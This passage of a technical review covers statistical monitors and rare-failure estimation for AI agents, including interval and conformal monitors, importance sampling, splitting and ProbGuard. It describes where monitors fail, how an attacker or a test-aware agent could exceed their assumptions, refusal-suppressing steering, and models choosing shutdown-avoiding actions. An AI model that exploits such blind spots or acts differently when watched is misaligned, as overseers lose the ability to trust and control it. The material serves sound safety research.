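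On the smaller evasion model, a monitor with point estimates reported too low a risk on almost half of the traces. The interval monitor almost always reported too high a risk, and it did not miss more violations than the ideal monitor at any threshold. Most of the underestimates were small. To show that they can be large, Skurka and colleagues built an extra system in which some regions are extremely unlikely to be visited. The point-estimate monitor sometimes gave dangerous traces in this system a low risk because it had estimated their probabilities from very few samples, while the interval monitor's ranges were still wide.

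On the four smaller systems, the interval monitors raised only modestly more false alarms than the ideal monitor. The refinement loop cut the data needed for an equally good monitor by about a third on one version of the larger evasion model, but it made little difference on the small airport model.

Some tests used "coarse" versions of the systems, in which the learner received only some of the relevant variables. On coarse snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated the risk on a significant number of traces, though fewer than the point-estimate monitor. The intervals account for having too few samples, but not for having the wrong states. When the states are wrong, more data only narrows the intervals around a misleading average.

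The method also failed on the largest systems. Learning on the 21,520-state model did not finish within 12 hours. It finished for the 10,760-state model and a coarse version of the 21,520-state one, but every method, including the interval method, produced risk estimates far from the ideal monitor's. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the refinement too early and that violations were much rarer in these systems. A model of an office agent with separate states for files, permissions and requests would easily exceed 10,000 states.

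### Proving that a monitor is right about its model

These experiments check a monitor on a few hundred traces. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) presents a way to check all traces up to a given length when the hidden Markov model is known. The monitors are small automata that read observations and either raise an alarm or don't. They do no probability calculations during operation, so they can run on very limited hardware.

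In the main example, a car's sensor can recognize a dry road but can't tell whether the car is on an icy road or has left the road. The probability that the car has left the road is 10% after the observations "dry, icy" and 59% after "dry, icy, icy". With an alarm threshold of 25%, an automaton that raises the alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct on every trace of up to three observations.

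A monitor is *correct* if it raises an alarm on every trace whose risk is above an upper threshold and on none whose risk is below a lower threshold. The two thresholds can be equal. If they aren't, the monitor may give either verdict on traces whose risk is between them.

Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking whether a monitor is correct is coNP-complete. A program can quickly confirm that a monitor is wrong about a given trace, but no known method can always quickly show that no such trace exists. Even approximating the highest risk of any trace is hard. Their program searches for a wrong verdict by treating the observations as choices in a Markov decision process and sending runs that don't match the chosen trace back to the start. Existing software solves the resulting problem with heuristics that are often fast but take exponential time in the worst case.

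The same program can build correct monitors. A learning algorithm queries the risk of individual traces and proposes an automaton that fits the results. The program first tests the proposal on up to 200 sampled traces, which catches common mistakes quickly, and then searches all traces for a missed or false alarm. If it finds one, the learner uses it as a new example and proposes another automaton. If it finds none, the monitor is proven correct. This method produced monitors that are correct on 10²² traces, for models with thousands of states and monitors with more than 100 states. Longer traces increase the running time sharply, even for small models.

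The proof covers how the monitor uses the model, but the model may still be wrong. The method takes fixed probabilities as input, so it doesn't account for uncertainty in them. It does prevent a compact monitor from adding mistakes to those already in the model.

### Error margins without a model

*Conformal prediction* calculates error bounds for any predictor from its past errors on comparable data. It needs no states or transition probabilities, and the predictor can be a neural network that nobody understands. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) used it to build monitors for an aircraft and a self-driving car.

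The safety property has to come with a number that measures how far a run is from violating it. For a plane that must stay at least 50 meters from vehicles on the runway, this margin is the smallest distance during the landing minus 50. Engineers train a predictor on some of the recorded runs and set aside K others for *calibration*. For each calibration run, they compute

error = predicted margin − actual margin.

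A large positive error means that the predictor was too optimistic. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call this error C. In operation, the monitor stays silent only if the predicted margin is greater than C.

Suppose there are 99 calibration landings and δ is 0.05. Then p = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 12 meters, the monitor stays silent only when it predicts a distance of more than 62 meters. A bad predictor makes C larger and so causes more false alarms, but the guarantee still holds.

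The calculation works because the new landing's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 recorded errors. It is therefore among the lowest 95 with a probability of at least 95%. This assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the runs would not change their joint probability. Independent runs under unchanging conditions are exchangeable, but runs may not be if the agent saves notes from one to the next.

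For δ = 0.05, the method needs only 19 calibration runs, and C is then the largest error among them. With 18 runs, p would still be 19, but there would be no 19th error, so the margin would be infinite.

Lindemann and colleagues call this the *direct* method. Their *indirect* method puts an error bound on the system's predicted state at every future step, then computes the worst margin within those bounds. This shows which part of the safety property might be violated and when. But the method divides δ by the number of predicted steps H. With δ = 0.05 and 200 steps, each bound may fail with probability at most 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs.

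The first test of both methods used a simulated F-16 fighter jet, with 5,680 calibration runs. The monitor predicted whether the aircraft would drop below 750 meters in the next two seconds. With the direct method, the error stayed below C on 96 of 100 test runs; the target was 95. Whenever either method predicted safety, the aircraft stayed above 750 meters.

The second test used a driving simulator in which two neural-network controllers steered a car through a long left turn. Data was slow to collect, so there were only 200 calibration runs per controller, and Lindemann and colleagues tested only the direct method. For the property that the car stays close to the center of its lane, the error was below C on 95 of 100 runs for each controller. In one of the 100 runs with one controller, the monitor predicted safety but the car left the permitted zone.

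### What the 95% covers

A conformal guarantee limits how often the monitor is wrong on average, but it does not give a 95% probability that a particular run is safe.

The guarantee averages over situations. Suppose the error stays below C in every run without a "disk almost full" message but in only 80% of runs with one. If a quarter of the runs contain the message, the overall rate is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 80% = 95%. A 95% guarantee therefore holds even though the bound fails in one in five runs with the message. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, point out that the basic method uses the same C whatever the monitor has observed. They suggest dividing each error by a second predictor's estimate of its expected size, so that the margin grows in difficult situations. This can even out the errors across situations,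 but the guarantee is still an average over them.

Lindemann and colleagues note that their guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration runs and isn't conditional on the set the engineers happened to collect. With 200 calibration runs, the true success rate of a monitor built for 95% will usually be between 92% and 98%. With 5,680, it will be within about half a percentage point of 95%.

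For safety, the most serious problem is that the average includes all the safe runs. The guarantee limits the share of all runs in which the monitor predicts safety and a violation follows. The file-tidying agent loses data in about 2% of runs, so a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong in only about 2% of runs and meets a 5% target while missing every loss. The guarantee is informative only if δ is well below the failure rate, and δ = 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration runs.

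Engineers can instead calibrate only on runs that ended in a violation, which limits the share of violations that the monitor misses. Lindemann and colleagues cite earlier work with such a guarantee. To limit that share to 5%, the engineers need at least 19 recorded violations, which would take about 950 runs of the file-tidying agent to collect.

Finally, the guarantee covers only a single prediction, made for a time step fixed in advance, such as step 230 in the F-16 test. A monitor that makes a new prediction at each of 100 steps has 100 chances to be wrong. Dividing δ equally among the steps solves this, but for δ = 0.05 it raises the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to 1,999.

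### Allowing for changed conditions

Engineers often calibrate a monitor in a simulator and then use it in the real world, where the runs are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cover this kind of change, provided that engineers can bound its size.

One measure of size is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, the position of C in the sorted list of errors becomes

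p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

In the landing example with 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, allowing for a shift of up to 0.03 moves C from the 95th smallest error to the 98th. In effect, three of the five percentage points of permitted error are reserved for the change in conditions, which leaves two for ordinary prediction errors. Once ε reaches δ, none are left, and the margin becomes infinite regardless of how much calibration data there is.

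Small changes can use up much of the permitted error. In an example with F-16 altitude data, Zhao and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the noise from 3 feet to 3.5, which gave a shift of 0.142 when the permitted error was 0.2. The direct method reached its target of 80% only with the correction. In a second test, a simulated robot arm picked up a box and carried it past a human inspector. Moving the range of the box's starting positions by one centimeter in each direction gave a shift of 0.051.

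Finding ε is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing hundreds of runs from the old conditions with hundreds from the new ones. This is a sensible way to check the theory, but engineers with that many runs from the new conditions could recalibrate on those instead. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply the method to a simulated drone swarm. They acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly, and describe it as a parameter for making the monitor more robust. The guarantee then depends on the change being no larger than the engineer assumed.

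For AI agents, the change may be too large for any useful margin. On the slow office network in the earlier example, the file-tidying agent skipped the backup in 50% of runs instead of 20%. The distance between the two sets of traces is therefore at least 0.3, so a correction based on the traces can't support any δ of 0.3 or less. An agent that acts differently when it recognizes a test could produce an equally large change. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) describes conformal and shift-tolerant monitors as directly relevant to language models that face new prompts or adversarial contexts. That seems right when users' requests change gradually, but an attacker looking for prompts that fool the monitor has no reason to stay within ε.

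Another approach makes no assumptions about the distribution. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses *conformal decision theory*, which adjusts how cautious a system is after each observed outcome and controls its average loss over the long run. This suits frequent, minor mistakes, such as unnecessary or slightly late alarms. It is less suited to serious losses, such as a deleted archive, because it adjusts only after the harm has occurred.

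### Choosing between the two

One of the monitors without a learned model that Skurka and colleagues tested came from *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) and combined a neural network with conformal prediction. It was far less accurate than the interval monitors. On the larger evasion model, it also took longer to train, at 345 seconds on a graphics processor compared with 110 seconds on ordinary processors for the interval model.

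Skurka and colleagues attribute the poor results to the monitor's assumption that dynamics are *deterministic*, meaning that the same state always leads to the same future. In such a system, each state is either safe or unsafe, and the network only has to learn which. In their test systems, the same state can lead to either outcome, so the right answer is a probability. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using this monitor for random systems, but weak evidence against conformal prediction in general. It didn't include the method of Lindemann and colleagues, which predicts a margin and doesn't assume deterministic dynamics.

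The choice between an interval model and a conformal margin depends mostly on whether engineers trust their list of states. If they do, an interval model can bound the risk in each situation. For example, the risk of losing data might be at most 32% once the agent is deleting without a backup. If they don't, a conformal margin is still valid on average, and engineers can apply it to the output of a learned chain as easily as to that of a neural network. For the agent with the "disk almost full" error, the margin would correct the chain's overall error rate. It would not reveal that the errors are concentrated in the runs with the message unless engineers calibrate those runs separately, which requires knowing that the message matters.

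## What can be guaranteed about failures too rare to have been recorded?

The file-tidying agent had no losses in 80 recorded runs after a backup. Frequency estimation therefore puts the risk at zero, but these runs only support an upper limit on it, which is easy to calculate.

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. All n runs then succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which

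(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

because a system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the 80 runs with a backup, the bound is just under 4%. (It is one-sided, so it is a little lower than the upper end of a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.)

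| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, no failures | Runs needed, one failure | Time for the failure-free runs, at one minute each | Same, with 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 2 days | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 5.7 years | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 5,700 years | 5.7 years |

Even the middle row may not be strict enough for a widely used system. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one in a million messages happens about 2,500 times a day.

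### What zero failures in 20 runs means

Suppose none of the agent's 20 deletions without a backup had lost data. The 95% upper bound on the loss rate would be 14%. Frequency estimation would give a rate of zero, and Laplace smoothing with a constant of 1 would give 1/22, or 4.5%. A monitor with a 5% threshold would raise an alarm if it used the bound, but not if it used either estimate.

The zero and the 4.5% come from the assumptions built into the two methods, not from evidence about the agent. We would expect 20 safe deletions from an agent that never loses data, but also from one that loses data once in 1,000 deletions. With a smoothing constant of 0.01 instead of 1, the same 20 deletions give an estimate of 0.05%, about 90 times lower. The 14% bound needs no such assumption, but it does require independent runs under unchanging conditions.

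### Absolute and relative error

The PAC guarantees described so far limit the *absolute error*, the difference between the estimate and the true probability. With ε = 0.1, such a guarantee is useless for rare failures. A program that always outputs zero, without looking at any recordings, meets the guarantee for every failure with a probability below 10%. If the true probability is one in 10,000, an estimate of 10% also meets the guarantee, even though it is a thousand times too high.

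For rare failures, testers need a limit on the *relative error*, which is the difference as a share of the true probability. In n ordinary runs, the typical relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. To keep the relative error below r with about 95% confidence, testers need roughly

n ≈ 3.84 / (r² × p).

Estimating a one-in-10,000 failure probability to within 50% takes about 154,000 runs, of which about 15 will fail. Estimating it to within 10% takes 3.8 million runs and about 384 failures. The number of failures needed for a given precision is the same for any small probability, so estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10% takes 384 billion runs.

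### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies of the system running day and night. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

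They also argued that combining separately written programs does not solve this problem, because joint failures are too rare for testing to show that the programs fail independently. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs, a few thousand runs are enough to measure each program's failure rate. If those failures are independent, all three programs fail together only once in a billion runs. But if some common cause disables all three once in 100,000 runs, the joint failure rate is 10,000 times higher, and a few thousand runs will probably show no sign of it.

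A learned Markov chain calculates the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities of its transitions. It can therefore assign a one-in-a-billion probability to a path nobody has recorded, provided that every transition on the path appears in the recordings. The result is only as accurate as the Markov assumption that the next state depends solely on the current one.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone begins by considering every failure rate equally likely. After n runs without a failure, the probability that the next m runs also succeed is

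(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

For m = n, this is about one half, so a million runs without a failure give only even odds of another million. Someone who wants much better odds after a feasible amount of testing has to start with a strong belief that the system is reliable.

A Bayesian can reply that engineers often do have grounds for such a belief. Let θ be the probability, before testing, that the system can't fail in this way at all. If it can fail, let x be the probability that it nevertheless gets through n runs. After n clean runs, the probability of n more is

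[θ + (1 − θ)x²] / [θ + (1 − θ)x].

With θ = 0.9, the least favorable value of x is about 0.49, and the result is 97%. With θ = 0.5, the result is at least 83%. These minimums hold for any n and any distribution of failure rates among faulty systems, which is why engineers call the approach *conservative Bayesian inference*.

The argument is only as strong as the evidence for θ. For a small control program, that evidence might be a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, though the proof or the specification could be wrong. A language model can produce almost any text, so the claim that it can't fail at all is rarely believable. Engineers could instead claim that it fails less than once in a trillion runs, but they would need evidence other than test runs.

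### Importance sampling

Testers who can alter a system can make its failures common and then correct for the change. This is *importance sampling*. Write D(u) for the probability of trace u in the original system and D′(u) for its probability in the altered one. Testers record n traces from the altered system and estimate the original failure probability as

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ D(u)/D′(u),

where the sum runs over the traces that failed. The fraction D(u)/D′(u) is the *likelihood ratio*.

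Suppose an improved file-tidying agent skips the backup in 1% of runs and loses data in 1% of those, so it loses data once in 10,000 runs. The testers build a version in which both probabilities are 50%. About 250 of its 1,000 runs lose data, and each of these has a likelihood ratio of

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0004.

The estimate is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. The typical relative error is about 5.5%. Ordinary testing would need about 3.3 million runs for the same precision.

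The method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the agent also loses data after a backup in one run in 10,000, so the true total is two in 10,000. The altered version makes backups only about half as often, so 1,000 runs of it have about a 95% chance of including no such loss. The estimate is then half the true value, and nothing in the data reveals the problem. In the other 5% of cases, a single such loss is weighted so heavily that the estimate is about ten times too high. Testers therefore have to know roughly how the system fails before they can alter it usefully.

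Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee used importance sampling to train monitors. In his version of the merging algorithm, each trace adds its likelihood ratio, instead of 1, to the counts in the prefix tree. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, and the learned chain describes the original system even though the traces come from an altered version of it.

He tested this on the file-transfer protocol from PRISM's documentation, with 64 chunks and two retries. The thesis gives the failure probability as about 1.7 in 10,000, but this seems to be a mistake. The calculation used for 16 chunks gives 64 × 0.0000265, or about 1.7 in 1,000, which is consistent with the roughly 17 failures in each ordinary training set of 10,000 traces.

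Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee learned the reweighted model from only 1,000 traces, of which 500 were failures from the altered protocol and 500 were successes from the original. The weights kept the failures from counting for more than their true share. At horizons of up to 1,000 steps, the model's estimate of the risk from the starting state almost matched the true risk. For comparison, he learned 1,000 models from ordinary recordings, using 10,000 traces for each. Their training sets contained between 6 and 34 failures, and their risk estimates varied accordingly.

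A monitor needs accurate risk estimates in every state, so he also compared the distribution of estimated risks across all states with the true distribution. He used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is zero for identical distributions and at most one. It was 0.19 for the reweighted model and 0.63 for an ordinary model, even though he had picked an ordinary training set with a representative number of failures. This measure can miss errors, because swapping a model's estimates for a safe state and a dangerous one would not change its score.

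Importance sampling requires a system with adjustable parameters and a known likelihood ratio, both of which a simulator can provide. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee notes that the ratio is much harder to find when the traces come from running an entire real system. Language-model agents suit the method well because the model computes a probability for every token it writes. If testers alter only the language model, the probabilities of everything else, such as users' replies and the contents of files, cancel out of the ratio. Long texts are still a problem because small differences in token probabilities multiply. If the altered model is 5% more likely to write each of 200 tokens, that text's likelihood ratio is about 1/17,000, and a few texts with much larger ratios can dominate the estimate.

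### Splitting

*Splitting* leaves the system as it is and concentrates the testing on runs that are getting close to a failure. Testers choose a score that rises as a run approaches the failure and set levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to the failure itself. They copy the runs that reach one level, continue the copies, and count how many reach the next. The failure probability is the product

P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × P(reach L₃, given L₂) × …

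With six levels and a one-in-ten chance of passing each, the probability of failure is one in a million. Testers could estimate it with a typical error of about 23% from 6,000 partial runs, 1,000 per level, if the copies behave independently after they are made. Ordinary testing would need about 18 million full runs for the same accuracy. But testers must be able to save and restart the system, and they need a score that tracks the danger. If an agent deletes an archive in a single unexpected step, there are no intermediate levels to split on.

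### Estimating rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set an early benchmark. Wu and Hilton fed small language models random text of a specified kind, such as English words or Python code, and asked how often a chosen token would become the model's top prediction. They picked tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates from 4.3 billion samples. Each method being tested had to estimate these rates using only about 65,000 runs of the model.

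Wu and Hilton tried two ways of estimating how often a language model produces a chosen rare token. The first, importance sampling, used inputs altered to make the token more likely. The second, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find any input that produces the token. It records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from them. The most sophisticated version splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 recordings give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually the better of the two.

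That comparison depended on a correction that testers couldn't make in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the correction. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned zero because it had found no input that produced them. Activation extrapolation overestimated the probabilities, most severely for the rarest tokens.

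The paper's own method applies splitting to the activations. Its estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token. It also assumes that the distribution it samples from, which is fitted to the recorded activations, has the right tails. On random hexadecimal text the tails were wrong, and some estimates were far too low. Which method did best depended on how heavily the error measure penalized underestimates, and the overestimating method did best when the penalty was severe. A monitor's designer might also prefer overestimates and accept extra false alarms.

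In these tests, the randomness came from the inputs, but a chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions from each of five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled randomly 10,000 times per question.

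To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations to make refusals less likely. They kept this version close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching back to the original after the first part of the answer. Tokens generated after the switch have a likelihood ratio of one, which limits how much the importance weights can vary. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

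The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable way to judge whether an answer is harmful. It also assumes that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. Ordinary sampling can check this assumption only for fairly common failures, since 10,000 harmless answers rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000.

An estimate for one question is also weak evidence about similar questions. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each question 25 times without trying to make the questions more effective. For one question, the most harmful rewording raised the estimate for the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

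Liu and colleagues instead apply splitting to the text as the model writes it. At set points, their program groups partial answers by how promising they look. It copies answers in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups.

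The choice of groups still affects efficiency. The test used a small story-writing model that continued one opening with toxic text about once in 80,000 attempts. Grouping first by the network's internal activations and later by a toxicity score was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Compared with ordinary sampling, grouping by the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, a single estimate from 14,336 samples typically had an error larger than the probability it was estimating.

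Samples from the splitting method remain useful when a company changes its definition of harm. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the samples. The splitting estimates were off by at most 14%, while two methods that had steered the model toward the original kind of failure underestimated the new probability by about 60%.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

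Importance sampling and splitting cause many failures on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, warn that this may be dangerous even during testing if the failures are severe. An alternative is to measure how close each test input comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the closest ones.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behavior when someone samples an answer. A query can have an elicitation probability of one in a million without ever producing the behavior in a test. They convert each probability p to a score,

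ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, with ψ on one axis and the logarithm of how rare such a score is on the other. The line then gives the score to expect from the worst query in a much larger set.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. A straight line in ψ means it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. One query in 10,000 should therefore reach 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. A developer who has tested 1,000 queries can thus expect the worst of 100,000 queries to elicit the behavior about once in 60 attempts.

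Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all their worst-query tests, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

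In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown, under different system prompts. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned action were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the average error was 14 points on questions where no tested prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

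The largest deployment in these tests was about 1,000 times the size of the smallest test set. Going further relies on the line staying straight. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes three shapes that the tail of a distribution can have: heavy, exponential or bounded. A parameter ξ distinguishes them and is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential tails and negative for bounded ones. Jones and colleagues' line assumes that the scores have an exponential tail. In the standard model, a score R times rarer than some high threshold lies above it by

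σ × (R^ξ − 1) / ξ,

or σ × ln R if ξ = 0, where σ sets the scale. For ξ = −0.3, 0 and 0.3, a score ten times rarer than the threshold lies 1.7σ, 2.3σ and 3.3σ above it. A score 1,000 times rarer lies 2.9σ, 6.9σ and 23σ above it. Ten test scores are too few to distinguish reliably between these shapes, so the data may fit the line well and still leave the forecast far off.

The forecast also assumes that the test set includes every kind of query that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in 100 million prompts and usually makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about 100. The line would then describe only the other prompts, even if it were straight. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come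 from the same distribution, so the forecast doesn't cover failures that are rare in tests but common in use.

These problems appear with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

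One proposal is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. The training repeatedly splits a set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, makes the forecast from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error about threefold.

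The training requires scores for task sets as large as the simulated deployment, so the method is most useful to a developer who will later need many forecasts from small test sets. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on new sets containing the same kinds of tasks as the training sets. The forecast can still miss failures caused by a kind of request that appears in neither the training sets nor the new ones.

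## How well do learned monitors work on AI agents?

ProbGuard, which Wang and colleagues first published in August 2025 as Pro2Guard, combines most of the steps described so far in one monitor. They tested it on a household agent and a self-driving system.

### How ProbGuard works

An engineer starts with *predicates*, which are yes-or-no statements about the agent's situation. The stove rule needs three: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the agent has been away for at least ten minutes. Each combination of answers is one state of a Markov chain, so three predicates give at most eight states, minus any that make no sense. The engineer also lists impossible transitions, such as a car reaching its destination after it has crashed. These definitions took about 200 lines of code for the household agent and 250 for the car.

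ProbGuard then counts the transitions in recorded runs and adds 1 to the count of every transition the engineer considers possible. It uses the resulting chain to compute and store the risk in each state, which is normally the probability that a violation ever happens from that state. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the risk for the current state and intervenes if it is above the threshold.

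An intervention either *halts* the run or *re-prompts* the agent by adding a warning to the text that the language model reads before it chooses its next action. The warning, which the agent can ignore, gives the safety rule, the current state, the transition that makes this state risky, and that transition's probability.

### The household agent

The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to carry out tasks in a simulated home. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs of each task and learned a chain from them.

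| Intervention | Alarm when the risk is above | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halting | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halting | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halting | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halting | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Re-prompting | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting at 10% eliminates almost all unsafe runs, but also most completed tasks. The table allows a rough check of how well the monitor distinguishes dangerous runs from safe ones. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed percentages add up to 100%, so every run apparently counts as one or the other. If halting only cuts some runs short, the monitor at the 10% threshold stopped 94% of the runs that would have become unsafe and 82% of those that would have been completed. At 50%, it stopped 47% and 31%, respectively.

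Stopping runs at random would give equal shares, so the monitor does slightly better than chance. The four thresholds together correspond to a score of about 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

ProbGuard's smoothing, which adds 1 to each count, may cause some of the false alarms. If a state has two possible next states, one of them unsafe, and all n recorded visits led to the safe one, the estimated risk after smoothing is at least 1/(n + 2). This is above 10% when there are fewer than eight recorded visits, which may be the case for many states in 30 runs.

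Re-prompting led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting at 50%, presumably because a warned agent can switch off the stove and continue the task. But the experiment didn't include an agent that received a general safety reminder at every step, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the predictions.

### The self-driving system

Apollo, the self-driving system, combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. The table shows the average number of seconds between the monitor's alarm and the violation in seven scenarios. The last row gives the share of safe drives on which the monitor went off.

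| Rule | Alarm above 70% risk | Above 50% | Above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop for a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stop for a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop for a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Avoid a collision, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Avoid a collision, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
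| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from the setting at which the monitor also raises an alarm on every safe drive. An alarm that sounded at the start of every drive would also have detected every violation, with even longer warnings. The monitor is usable only at the 70% setting, where four of the seven warnings are between 6 and 16 seconds and the other three are under a second. The shortest, 0.01 seconds, is less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to compute its estimate.

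False alarms are common because the estimated risks are high even in ordinary situations. In the first collision scenario, a left turn, a slow car with nobody in front of it has an estimated collision risk of 47%. If it should give way to another vehicle, the estimate is 57%. A 30% threshold flags both situations. The recordings came from scenarios designed to produce violations, which probably raised all the estimates.

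Wang and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. At the 70% setting, ProbGuard warned sooner than REDriver at its most sensitive setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. The comparison leaves out REDriver's false alarms, so it doesn't show which monitor is better.

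### Does ProbGuard's guarantee hold?

The researchers calculated how many traces a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would need, and their 30 traces are too few in every case. For the household agent, a guarantee that covers every CTL property takes between 530 and 100,000 traces, depending on the chain. That guarantee is impractical for the car, which stays in the same state for thousands of steps at a time, so B, the factor by which small errors can grow, is between 10 million and 100 million. For the car, the researchers therefore consider the weaker guarantee for a single property, which takes 185 to 1,016 traces.

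Even the figure of 100,000 seems too low. The largest B for the household agent is 481. With the formula that Wang and colleagues print, the calculation is:

- (1.1 × 481)² = 529.1² ≈ 280,000.
- H, the number from the stopping rule, is at least 46.
- 280,000 × 46 ≈ 12.9 million visits to each state.

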